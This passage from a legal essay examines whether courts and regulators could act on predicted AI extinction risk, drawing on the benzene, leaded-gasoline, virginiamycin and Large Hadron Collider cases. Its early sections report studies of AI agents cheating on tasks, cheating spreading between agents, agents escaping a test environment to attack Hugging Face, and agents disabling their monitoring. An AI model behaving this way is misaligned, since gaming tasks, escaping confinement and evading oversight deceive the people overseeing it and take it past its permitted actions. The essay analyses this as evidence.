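Opposing lawyers could reasonably question these results. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Someone has to decide what counts as cheating, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. He plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that a computer can identify the cheating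 automatically. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found in four scenarios that results can also change a good deal with the wording of the instructions. These problems seem manageable, since the lawyers could ask a court to let their own expert see the items in confidence and repeat the tests.

Gray Swan's figures could therefore support the claim that a particular model often cheats on certain kinds of tasks, which could be important in an ordinary negligence case. If a company let Gemini 3.8 Flash manage a hospital's files and the model deleted patient records, the 62.8% rate would help show that the company should have expected trouble.

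Other experiments could help show what caused such an accident. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's successful cheat later cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The rate more than doubled, so the experiment would pass the doubled-risk test, with about 54% of the cheating in the first group due to what the agents had seen. Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, also followed plans he had registered in advance.

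The gap arises when an expert infers a risk of extinction from these results. The first step in that inference is that cheating on minor tasks signals worse trouble when more is at stake, which is the headline claim of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Some evidence supports this step. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also cites Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

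An expert would next have to predict how systems much more capable than today's will behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. But CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspect training methods are responsible. The nearly eightyfold difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash also suggests that "AI" has no single cheating rate to project. An expert therefore could not simply extrapolate from today's models to predict whether future ones will cheat more or less.

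Finally, the expert would have to show that people would fail to stop the misbehavior and that it would kill everyone. Vaid's results offer a little evidence for the first point, because 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. None of these experiments tests whether the misbehavior would kill everyone. Joiner's experts faced similar objections to their mouse studies, because the mice were infants, received far larger doses than he did and had a different disease. Inferring human extinction from the deletion of a colleague's file would require a larger leap than those experts made.

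Stevens would want a judge to consider the arguments, surveys and experiments together. This could help, because the experiments supply evidence for the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument, and the argument explains why the experiments might matter. But even together, the three do not provide a measured probability for the last part of the chain.

### The objection that extinction can happen only once

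Judges developed the *Daubert* factors mainly in cases about drugs and chemicals, where the same harm affects many people and researchers can count the cases. The plaintiff could reply that nobody can measure how often forecasts of human extinction are wrong, and that waiting for a first case would leave nobody alive to report it. A court that applied the factors strictly would exclude testimony about every unprecedented disaster, including an imminent one.

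This is a good argument against insisting on an error rate, and the law does not always require one. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges may set aside factors that do not suit an expert's field. They should still expect the expert to testify with the intellectual rigor that is standard in that field.

The argument is a weaker excuse for a lack of testing. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown in a new type of reactor before one has occurred, because they have measured how often pumps and valves fail. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider could point to higher-energy cosmic rays that had struck the Earth for billions of years. Both harms were unprecedented, but important parts of each argument rested on observations. Carlsmith had no comparable observations for his middle steps in 2021. Experiments on AI models are beginning to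 provide them, so courts may become more receptive to part of his argument as the evidence improves.

Rule 702 may also matter less in a lawsuit that could prevent a catastrophe. The plaintiff would need an injunction, and a judge considering a preliminary one can look at evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. Judges also have less reason to screen experts in advance when there is no jury. In *Joiner*, Justice Stephen Breyer encouraged judges to appoint their own experts, whom bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences could recommend. An independent expert could tell a judge which claims about AI risk the evidence supports, but would have no better data on extinction than the plaintiff's expert.

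Regulators have more freedom because Rule 702 governs testimony in court, not the evidence an agency uses to support a regulation. Stevens noted that when the EPA weighs studies together to assess a cancer risk, it uses a somewhat different threshold from the one a plaintiff must meet at trial.

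## Benzene and virginiamycin: how much evidence a regulator needs

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers to cut the benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuel and many solvents, and everyone in the country breathes a little of it. It causes leukemia at high concentrations. OSHA needed no injured plaintiff, and Rule 702 did not apply to its evidence, but it had to defend the new limit in court against the companies that would pay for it. They objected that OSHA had almost no evidence of harm at 10 ppm or below.

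OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. Refineries that produced benzene would have to invest $24 million to protect 300 people.

### What OSHA knew about low doses

Government researchers had found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among workers at two Ohio plants. Their report mistakenly put past exposures at 15 ppm or less, and OSHA eventually conceded that it could not link the extra cases to any particular exposure level.

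That left a study by Dow Chemical of 594 workers. Three had died of leukemia when the expected number was 0.2, and none of the three appeared to have breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more leukemia deaths only about 0.1% of the time. But the three had probably worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. Dow's researchers did not regard the result as proof.

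OSHA therefore relied on its general policy for carcinogens. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that a substance that causes cancer at high doses carries some risk at every dose unless someone proved that a safe level existed. Nobody could prove that for benzene, so the policy required the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford. OSHA did not estimate how many people would die at 10 ppm. An industry witness estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected his estimate as unreliable and said that it had to choose the most protective limit in any case.

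### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The Supreme Court struck down the 1 ppm limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). No opinion had a majority, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main one, called the plurality opinion. Congress had authorized standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since driving a car is risky but few people call it unsafe. Before lowering the limit, he concluded, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" at 10 ppm. Without that requirement, OSHA could impose huge costs for little benefit, and it could do so for many substances, because a government list already contained 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens.

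Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor carries a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider it significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

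The industry witness's estimate was much closer to the second example. Two deaths every six years come to 15 over a 45-year career, and 15 deaths among 30,000 workers is a risk of 1 in 2,000. OSHA might have been able to defend its rule even with the industry's number if it had explained why it considered that risk significant, but it had treated the size of the risk as irrelevant.

Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that exposure to benzene at 10 ppm posed a significant risk. The harm itself could still be unlikely, as in the earlier example of the woman with a 2% risk of cancer.

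Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion with the burden of proof and the two examples. A fourth accepted the significant-risk requirement. The fifth vote came from Justice William Rehnquist, who thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed a basic policy choice to an agency. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not also have to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs.

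The plurality let OSHA act without scientific certainty or an exact probability of harm. The agency could interpret data using cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. For example, OSHA could assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. If 100 ppm caused 50 deaths per 1,000 workers, that assumption would give 5 per 1,000 at 10 ppm, even if nobody had studied workers at that level. Stevens added that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests below the legal limit, and tighten the limit if the results were worse than expected.

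### Marshall's dissent and nine years of delay

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the plurality had invented the significant-risk requirement. In the section on toxic materials, Congress had told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer material harm to health. He also thought the requirement might be impossible to meet, because leukemia can appear more than 20 years after exposure and few employers had measured benzene levels that long ago. He feared that OSHA would either do nothing or "deceive the public" with numbers that depended on arbitrary assumptions, while workers bore the risk.

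Stevens replied that OSHA had never really tried to estimate the risk. Later events support him on this point. By 1986, the D.C. Circuit could describe it as undisputed, in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, that benzene "poses significant health risks". In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time estimating that 45 years at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, 95 times the risk in the gasoline example. But Marshall was right about the harm from waiting, because the old limit had stayed in force for nine more years.

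### Leaded gasoline and the meaning of "endanger"

Four years before the benzene decision, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let the EPA act on incomplete evidence. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual or at least probable harm. They won before a three-judge panel, but the full court upheld the rule, five to four.

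Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses, so Congress had allowed the EPA to act before anyone was hurt. He also wrote that danger does not require a fixed probability, because a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one. This is close to the expected-value test that Andrew Sand proposed for standing, though Wright was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution.

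Wright relied on *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), in which a company was dumping asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Under an "acceptable but unproved medical theory," swallowing the fibers could cause cancer. The appeals court found that the dumping endangered health, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the probability of harm seemed low.

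The evidence on lead was better. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, and nobody disputed that lead is poisonous. It was harder to show how much of the lead in children's blood came from cars, because children also got lead from food and old paint. The EPA suspected that lead from exhaust settled as dust, which toddlers then swallowed. Researchers had found more lead in house dust near busy roads and more on the hands of children who lived with such dust. In Newark, lead poisoning and excessive exposure were twice as common among children living close to major roads. But the EPA admitted that no single study connected all the steps.

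Wright held that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when a statute was precautionary and the evidence was at the frontiers of science. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary findings and projections from imperfect data, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". It could also add the lead from cars to the lead from other sources, even if neither would be dangerous alone.

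Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented. He compared the EPA's reasoning to a chain and thought a missing link forced the agency to make an arbitrary jump. He believed that real risk assessment rests on facts alone and that professional gamblers would smile at any other theory. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) pointed out that the vote was close and that the judges disagreed deeply.

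The majority limited the principle that severity can make up for low probability. In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit cited an earlier case about a nuclear reactor, in which the worst possible accident was so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention. Some limit is necessary, because expected value alone would justify action against almost any imaginable disaster. If 30,000 workers each face a one in a thousand risk of death, about 30 will die. A catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people has the same expected deaths at a probability of about 1 in 270 million.

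In 1977 Congress approved the *Ethyl* approach by changing the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", the phrase at issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

### Deference after Loper Bright

The judges in *Ethyl* deferred to the EPA on both what "endanger" meant and whether leaded gasoline was dangerous. Courts today still defer to agencies on whether something is dangerous, but no longer on what a statute's words mean.

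In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishers to paying for government observers on their boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984). Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may consider the agency's view, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it decide what is "appropriate". Courts would probably still accept *Ethyl*'s interpretation of "endanger", because Wright thought the EPA's reading was correct as well as reasonable.

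*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings and policy choices. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. The Court repeated this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a proposed Utah railway. But agencies still have to explain their decisions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air pollution plan because the EPA had probably not answered a reasonable objection to it.

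If Congress told an agency to prevent AI systems from endangering the public, a court would therefore decide for itself what "endanger" meant. But it would probably defer to the agency's forecast of how often future systems might escape human control, if the forecast was well explained. It would give the same deference to an agency that looked at the evidence and forecast little danger.

An agency without such a statute would have a harder time. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it needs clear permission from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political significance. Stevens similarly doubted in the benzene case that Congress meant to give OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry" without saying so clearly. An agency that used an old, general law to stop companies from training large AI models would probably lose before a court considered its evidence.

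### An antibiotic in animal feed

For decades, European farmers mixed small amounts of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. One of these was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. It is related to drugs that doctors use when other antibiotics fail. Scientists worried that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related drugs would then no longer kill those bacteria.

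Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998 and asked the European Union to do the same. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway.

Pfizer sued and asked the court to suspend the ban until it had decided the case. The judge refused in 1999. According to a European Court of Justice press release, he found that the risk of resistance could not be ruled out and that the consequences would be very serious.

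The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) gave its final judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). It held that the precautionary principle does not require "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real or how serious it would be. If it did, authorities would have to wait until people fell ill. But the court also ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*). Nobody can prove that a product carries no risk, so a regulator who could act on a bare possibility could ban anything. Stevens had a similar concern about OSHA's policy on carcinogens. Under the judgment, the data available when the authorities act must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if important questions remain open.

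The Court of First Instance separated the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about how much risk to accept. Scientific committees advise on the assessment, but they are not accountable to voters and cannot make the political decision. The EU institutions could therefore reject their committee's conclusion, as long as they explained why with reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's. They could also accept parts of the committee's analysis without accepting its conclusion.

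The ministers had used parts of the committee's analysis in this way, together with reports from international and national health bodies. They could also cite a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The experiment showed that such a transfer was possible but did not measure how often it happened in people.

The judges asked only whether the institutions had made an obvious error in banning virginiamycin, and found none. The institutions had some evidence for the risk, and the harm could be severe. Farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, as Swedish farmers had done since 1986. UNEP, the UN's environment program, records that the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including those about the risk assessment and the precautionary principle. *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (Times Higher Education,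 2002) reported that the court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics on the same day.

Later data supported part of the ministers' reasoning. Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) found that resistance to virginiamycin in one kind of gut bacteria from Danish chickens rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997, then fell to 34% by 2000, after the Danish ban. This is good evidence that virginiamycin in feed was making bacteria in chickens resistant, but it does not show how many patients the ban protected.

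EU authorities can also lose in court for doing too little. In 2007 the Court of First Instance canceled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the evidence left reasonable doubts about its safety. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) treats the precautionary principle as a limit on EU institutions' broad discretion as well as a permission to act.

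### Applying the three tests to AI

Suppose a regulator had clear authority to regulate advanced AI and banned the training of systems above a certain capability, because humans might lose control of them and go extinct.

The estimates of AI risk used earlier are large enough for the benzene test. The invented estimate of 4% is 40 in 1,000, and even the skeptical 0.16% is 1.6 in 1,000, which is above Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. The difficulty would be showing that a risk of that size was more likely than not to be real. The regulator might use surveys of AI researchers to show that a body of reputable scientific thought supports cautious assumptions. But Stevens allowed such assumptions for interpreting data, and there are no data on the last steps of the argument. OSHA knew that benzene had killed people at high doses and was inferring a smaller effect from that,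 while an AI regulator would have to infer a far larger harm than anyone has seen.

*Ethyl* is more favorable, because the regulator could rely on the severity of extinction and would not have to prove every step. Preliminary experiments on current models are the sort of evidence Wright was willing to consider. However, scientists had already observed both lead in gasoline and lead poisoning in children, and the gaps in the EPA's evidence were in the connection between them. Nobody has observed the final step of the AI argument, so Wilkey's objection about missing links would be harder to answer. A company would also cite the footnote about the nuclear reactor, and the regulator could reply that many AI researchers do not consider an AI catastrophe that unlikely.

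Under *Pfizer*, the outcome would probably depend on what the regulator banned. Staged tests of AI models resemble the experiment on rats, since they show that a behavior can occur but not how often it will cause harm outside the laboratory. The tests might be enough to support a ban on releasing agents that disable their own monitoring. A ban on all training above a certain level would rely much more on the later steps, which a company would call conjecture.

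| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AI agents cheat or conceal what they did | Repeated tests on many models | The testers decide what counts as cheating |
| More capable systems will do this in more dangerous ways | Some experiments in which models that learned to cheat later behaved worse | The tendency varies between developers and does not clearly grow with capability |
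| People will fail to notice or stop it | A few experiments, such as those in which agents cheated despite an AI reviewer | Companies and governments will respond as the danger grows |
| Everyone dies | Argument only | Pure conjecture |

A regulator also has a stronger case for a less drastic rule. The EPA reduced lead in stages, and the court in *Reserve Mining* gave the company time because the probability of harm seemed low. Rules that require developers to test their models, monitor them and report incidents cost much less than a ban on training, so a regulator would need less evidence to defend them. The results would also show whether the regulator's assumptions were too cautious or not cautious enough, as Stevens expected medical tests to do for benzene. The EU's AI Act already imposes some duties of this kind on developers of the most capable models. But monitoring helps only if warning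 signs appear while people can still act on them.

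## The lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest earlier example of a catastrophe predicted only by argument comes from physics. Several people asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The LHC is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer ring-shaped tunnel beneath the border between Switzerland and France. It smashes together two beams of protons traveling at almost the speed of light so that physicists can study the fragments. CERN, a laboratory that then had 20 European member states, started the machine in September 2008.

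### Black holes, cosmic rays and white dwarfs

According to some theories, space has extra dimensions that people cannot perceive. If so, gravity may be much stronger over tiny distances than it seems, and the LHC's collisions might squeeze matter into microscopic black holes. The critics feared that one of these would survive, settle inside the Earth and eventually swallow the planet.

Most physicists ruled this out, for reasons that BVerfG (2010), an order of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, sets out in turn:

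1. The LHC might not have enough energy to make any black holes.
2. Any that it made would evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted.
3. Even if they did not evaporate, cosmic rays have always caused the same kind of collision when they strike the atmosphere, and they have done the Earth no harm.
4. White dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, could not exist if microscopic black holes were able to destroy objects in space.

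The fourth reason fills a gap in the third. A cosmic ray hits an air molecule that is almost standing still, so a black hole made this way would keep moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on and could leave one moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, so their survival is better evidence of safety than the Earth's.

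The argument that the LHC was safe changed several times. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists promised that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black hole would evaporate, but the next year a leading expert on black hole evaporation questioned whether it happens. By 2008 CERN was arguing that under some assumptions a black hole would grow too slowly to be dangerous, and that under the others, observations of white dwarfs ruled out the danger.

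Johnson suspects that CERN's physicists were reasoning toward the answer they wanted. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, gave that suspicion some support when he called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", but he explained that the answer always came back to cosmic rays. An argument with several layers can still be sound if one of them fails, as long as the others do not depend on it.

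### Sancho v. Department of Energy

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008. Besides the black hole, they described two runaway reactions. One would turn the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of unusual matter, and the other would begin with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. They named CERN as a defendant, along with the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the collider.

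The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. They also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor ruled at the hearing that it did not bind the United States.

On September 26, 2008, Judge Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* because the United States had too little money in the collider, and too little control over it, to make the project a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act. The country had no vote on CERN's council and had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, or about 9%. An earlier court had found that 10% of a project was too little. Gillmor did not rule on standing or on whether the collider was safe. She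 recognized that scientists disagreed about the danger, but she did not think Congress had passed the statute so that they could settle the matter in federal court.

Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that he lacked standing. At most, he had alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury in fact. The judges added that he would also have failed on causation and redressability. The US government did not control CERN, so its failure to write an environmental report could not cause the collider to destroy the Earth. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no court order would have affected the collider.

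The judges' points about control are hard to fault, but they stated their conclusion about injury without explaining it. They did not mention black holes, cosmic rays or CERN's safety report, or say what would have made the fear less speculative. The decision is three pages long and is not precedent.

Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the European Court of Human Rights also refused to block the start of the collider in 2008, but postponed ruling on opponents' claim that the experiment violated the right to life.

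### Germany's sliding scale

The most thorough ruling came after a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from CERN, sued Germany. Because CERN has immunity from national courts, she asked the courts to make Germany, a CERN member state, press CERN to limit the collisions to energies that older accelerators had already used. In the worst case, she said, the planet had less than five years left. When the administrative courts refused a temporary order, she complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany was failing in its duty to protect her life and health.

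On February 18, 2010, a panel of the court declined to take the case, but it did not require her to finish her main lawsuit first, as complainants sometimes must. The collider would have reached the energy she feared before that lawsuit ended, and the court reasoned that, if she was right, she would by then have lost her rights for good. American judges who require an injury to be imminent have no settled answer to this problem.

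Under the order, the state may have to protect people from a danger derived only from theory. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability that triggers this duty.

| Possible harm | When the state must act |
|---|---|
| Harm to life or health in general | Above a threshold of probability that falls as the harm grows |
| Severe harm to many people | Once anyone can recognize a tendency toward it |
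| A disaster of apocalyptic size caused by a scientific project | Unless current science and technology "practically exclude" it |

Judge Wright made a similar point about leaded gasoline in *Ethyl*, reasoning that a small chance of a great harm could endanger the public. The German judges went further by setting a separate standard for the worst cases, though they gave no numbers. Suppose a 1 in 100 chance of one death were just enough to require action. If the threshold fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster that would kill 8 billion people would require action at a probability of 1 in 800 billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so stating the standard in words is probably more honest.

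A harm can be "practically excluded" without being impossible, because the court distinguished reasonable doubt from residual risk. A doubt is reasonable if it can arise under the scientific premises that experts currently accept. For a catastrophe, it is enough that scientists are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or at least cannot completely exclude one. The state must then take suitable precautions, and if it is helping to create the danger, it must stop doing so.

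Purely hypothetical chains of cause and effect do not raise reasonable doubt of this kind. They are residual risks, which nobody can exclude with absolute certainty because human knowledge has limits. The court held that everyone in a society that relies on science has to bear these risks, since otherwise large experiments at the frontier of knowledge would hardly be possible. The EU court took much the same position in *Pfizer* when it ruled out a hypothetical approach to risk.

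The government, not the courts, decides which side of the line a danger falls on. Officials who enter unknown scientific territory have a heightened responsibility to gather as much information as possible, have experts assess the risk, and consider every tenable scientific view, though they need not adopt them all. Judges check that officials have done this but do not decide the physics. A complainant can win only by showing that the state took no precautions or that its precautions were completely unsuitable or inadequate. Before the launch, Germany had taken the question seriously enough for a member of its parliament's research service to prepare a paper on it, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008).

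### Why this warning failed

These rules could help the woman only if she first showed that there was a danger. The court required a coherent explanation of how the experiment could cause the disaster, because officials otherwise could not tell warnings that deserve investigation from "hypothetical prophecies". According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges threw out her complaint because she could not give such an explanation.

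She had mainly demanded that Germany disprove the warning. The judges answered that nobody can support a warning by calling on the state to refute it. As far as the papers in the case showed, even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible argued only that nobody had yet refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most scientists who had studied the question rejected those premises and considered the models refuted.

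The details she offered did not help her case. The court held that general distrust of the laws of physics is not a reasonable doubt, and that someone who disputes those laws must at least address the evidence against her position at an adequate technical level. She had attacked a theorem on which the collider's safety did not depend, since later arguments in the safety case allow for black holes that do not evaporate. She had also proposed ideas she called the "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

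Her reasoning was also circular, because she cited the disasters she predicted as proof that the experiment was dangerous. No one can independently check a claim like that. The judges wrote that if courts accepted such claims, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

Even a harm as large as the destruction of the Earth does not excuse a complainant from showing at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster. The sliding scale lowers the probability she has to show, but not the standard for explaining how the harm would come about. The court contrasted her case with its earlier decisions on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

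This seems logically right to me, but it puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Few people can argue about particle physics at the level the court expected, and most of those who can have some connection with CERN. The woman had complained that the government just adopted the majority's view, which she thought played down the danger. The court answered that the executive may rely on established scientific knowledge. Relying on it is safe only if the experts' agreement is good evidence that they are right.

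She tried again and lost in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* identifies the court as a higher administrative court in Münster. By then the collider had found what appeared to be the Higgs boson, which physicists had hoped to find. *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes the judges as seeing "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports".

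### Putting numbers into an injunction

No court has weighed the feared disaster against the losses from stopping the collider. Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), worked out how an American judge might do it if a plaintiff overcame the obstacles that defeated Wagner. The plaintiff would ask for a preliminary injunction, since a trial could take years.

Judges have traditionally asked how likely the plaintiff is to win in the end and how badly she needs protection in the meantime, and some accept a weaker case on one point if the other is stronger. In one version of the test, she needs only to raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in her favor. An injunction against the collider would idle thousands of people and delay important discoveries for years, but if the plaintiff is right, running it could destroy the Earth and everyone on it. The hardships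 therefore tip sharply in her favor, and the outcome depends on whether her questions are serious. A judge might have to decide that within days, on the basis of physics that few people understand.

A natural response is to discount the disaster by its probability. Judge Posner had turned this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

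*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff is right, *H*ₚ is the harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose that wrongly stopping the LHC would cost $6 billion, roughly the price of building it. The judge should then stop it whenever the probability of disaster exceeds the figure in the last column of this table. The first three losses are estimates that Johnson discusses, all for a world of 6 billion people.

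| How to value the loss | Loss | Probability that justifies an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's low estimate ($50,000 per life, doubled to allow for future people) | $600 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $5 million per life | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 5 million |
| $129,000 per person per year until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | About 1 in 645 trillion |
| No price is high enough | Infinite | Anything above zero |

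The British astronomer Martin Rees once put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, though he later told Ellis that he had never made an estimate. A judge who used that figure would let the collider run under the first two valuations and stop it under the last two.

Johnson found the same instability when he reworked Posner's analysis of an older American collider. Posner assumed a 1 in a million chance of disaster over ten years and concluded that the collider would bring society a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised its yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These guesses were about as good as Posner's, but they turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

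### Pascal's mugging

The last row of the table is the most problematic. If the loss is infinite, a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite expected loss, while a probability of exactly zero gives none. CERN's main safety paper concluded there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". As Johnson points out, either number is a fair reading of those words, so the case would depend on a difference nobody can detect.

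Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Someone who always follows expected value will therefore hand over his wallet to anyone who promises a large enough reward. A plaintiff who seeks an injunction to prevent the end of the world can similarly make up for a tiny probability of harm by counting more future generations in the loss.

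The defendant can also claim an infinite loss. Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If a judge took that literally, stopping the collider would also risk extinction. The formula would then have an infinite loss on each side and give no answer.

A court could avoid the problem by capping the loss, but any cap would be arbitrary. It could also ignore probabilities below some floor, but it would then ignore a real danger just below that floor. The German order suggests a better approach, which is to require a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen. The mugger cannot explain how his powers work, so a court could reject his claim without multiplying the probability by the loss. But if a plaintiff has a coherent explanation and a probability of one in a billion, the judge still faces the problem shown in the table above.

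### Examining the experts

Johnson's solution is to leave the physics aside and ask how far the judge can trust the people who say the experiment is safe. He borrows part of his reasoning from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They observed that an expert who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

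*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The second part of the formula then comes to 1 in 10 million, 100 times her estimate, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

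This is a real objection to very small numbers, but it does not supply a better one. The 1 in 10,000 is the crucial figure and nobody knows it. An error in a safety paper does not make a collider dangerous, as Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), accepts. He concludes that judges should stop looking for a number and instead consider five things:

- **Theory.** A judge should be less confident in a safety argument if the theory behind it is new or changing quickly, as the theory of microscopic black holes was.
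- **Mistakes in the work.** In 1954 American scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would play no part in the reaction. The bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of 5, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Wishful thinking.** Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers at NASA went ahead despite engineers' warnings that its seals might fail in the cold.
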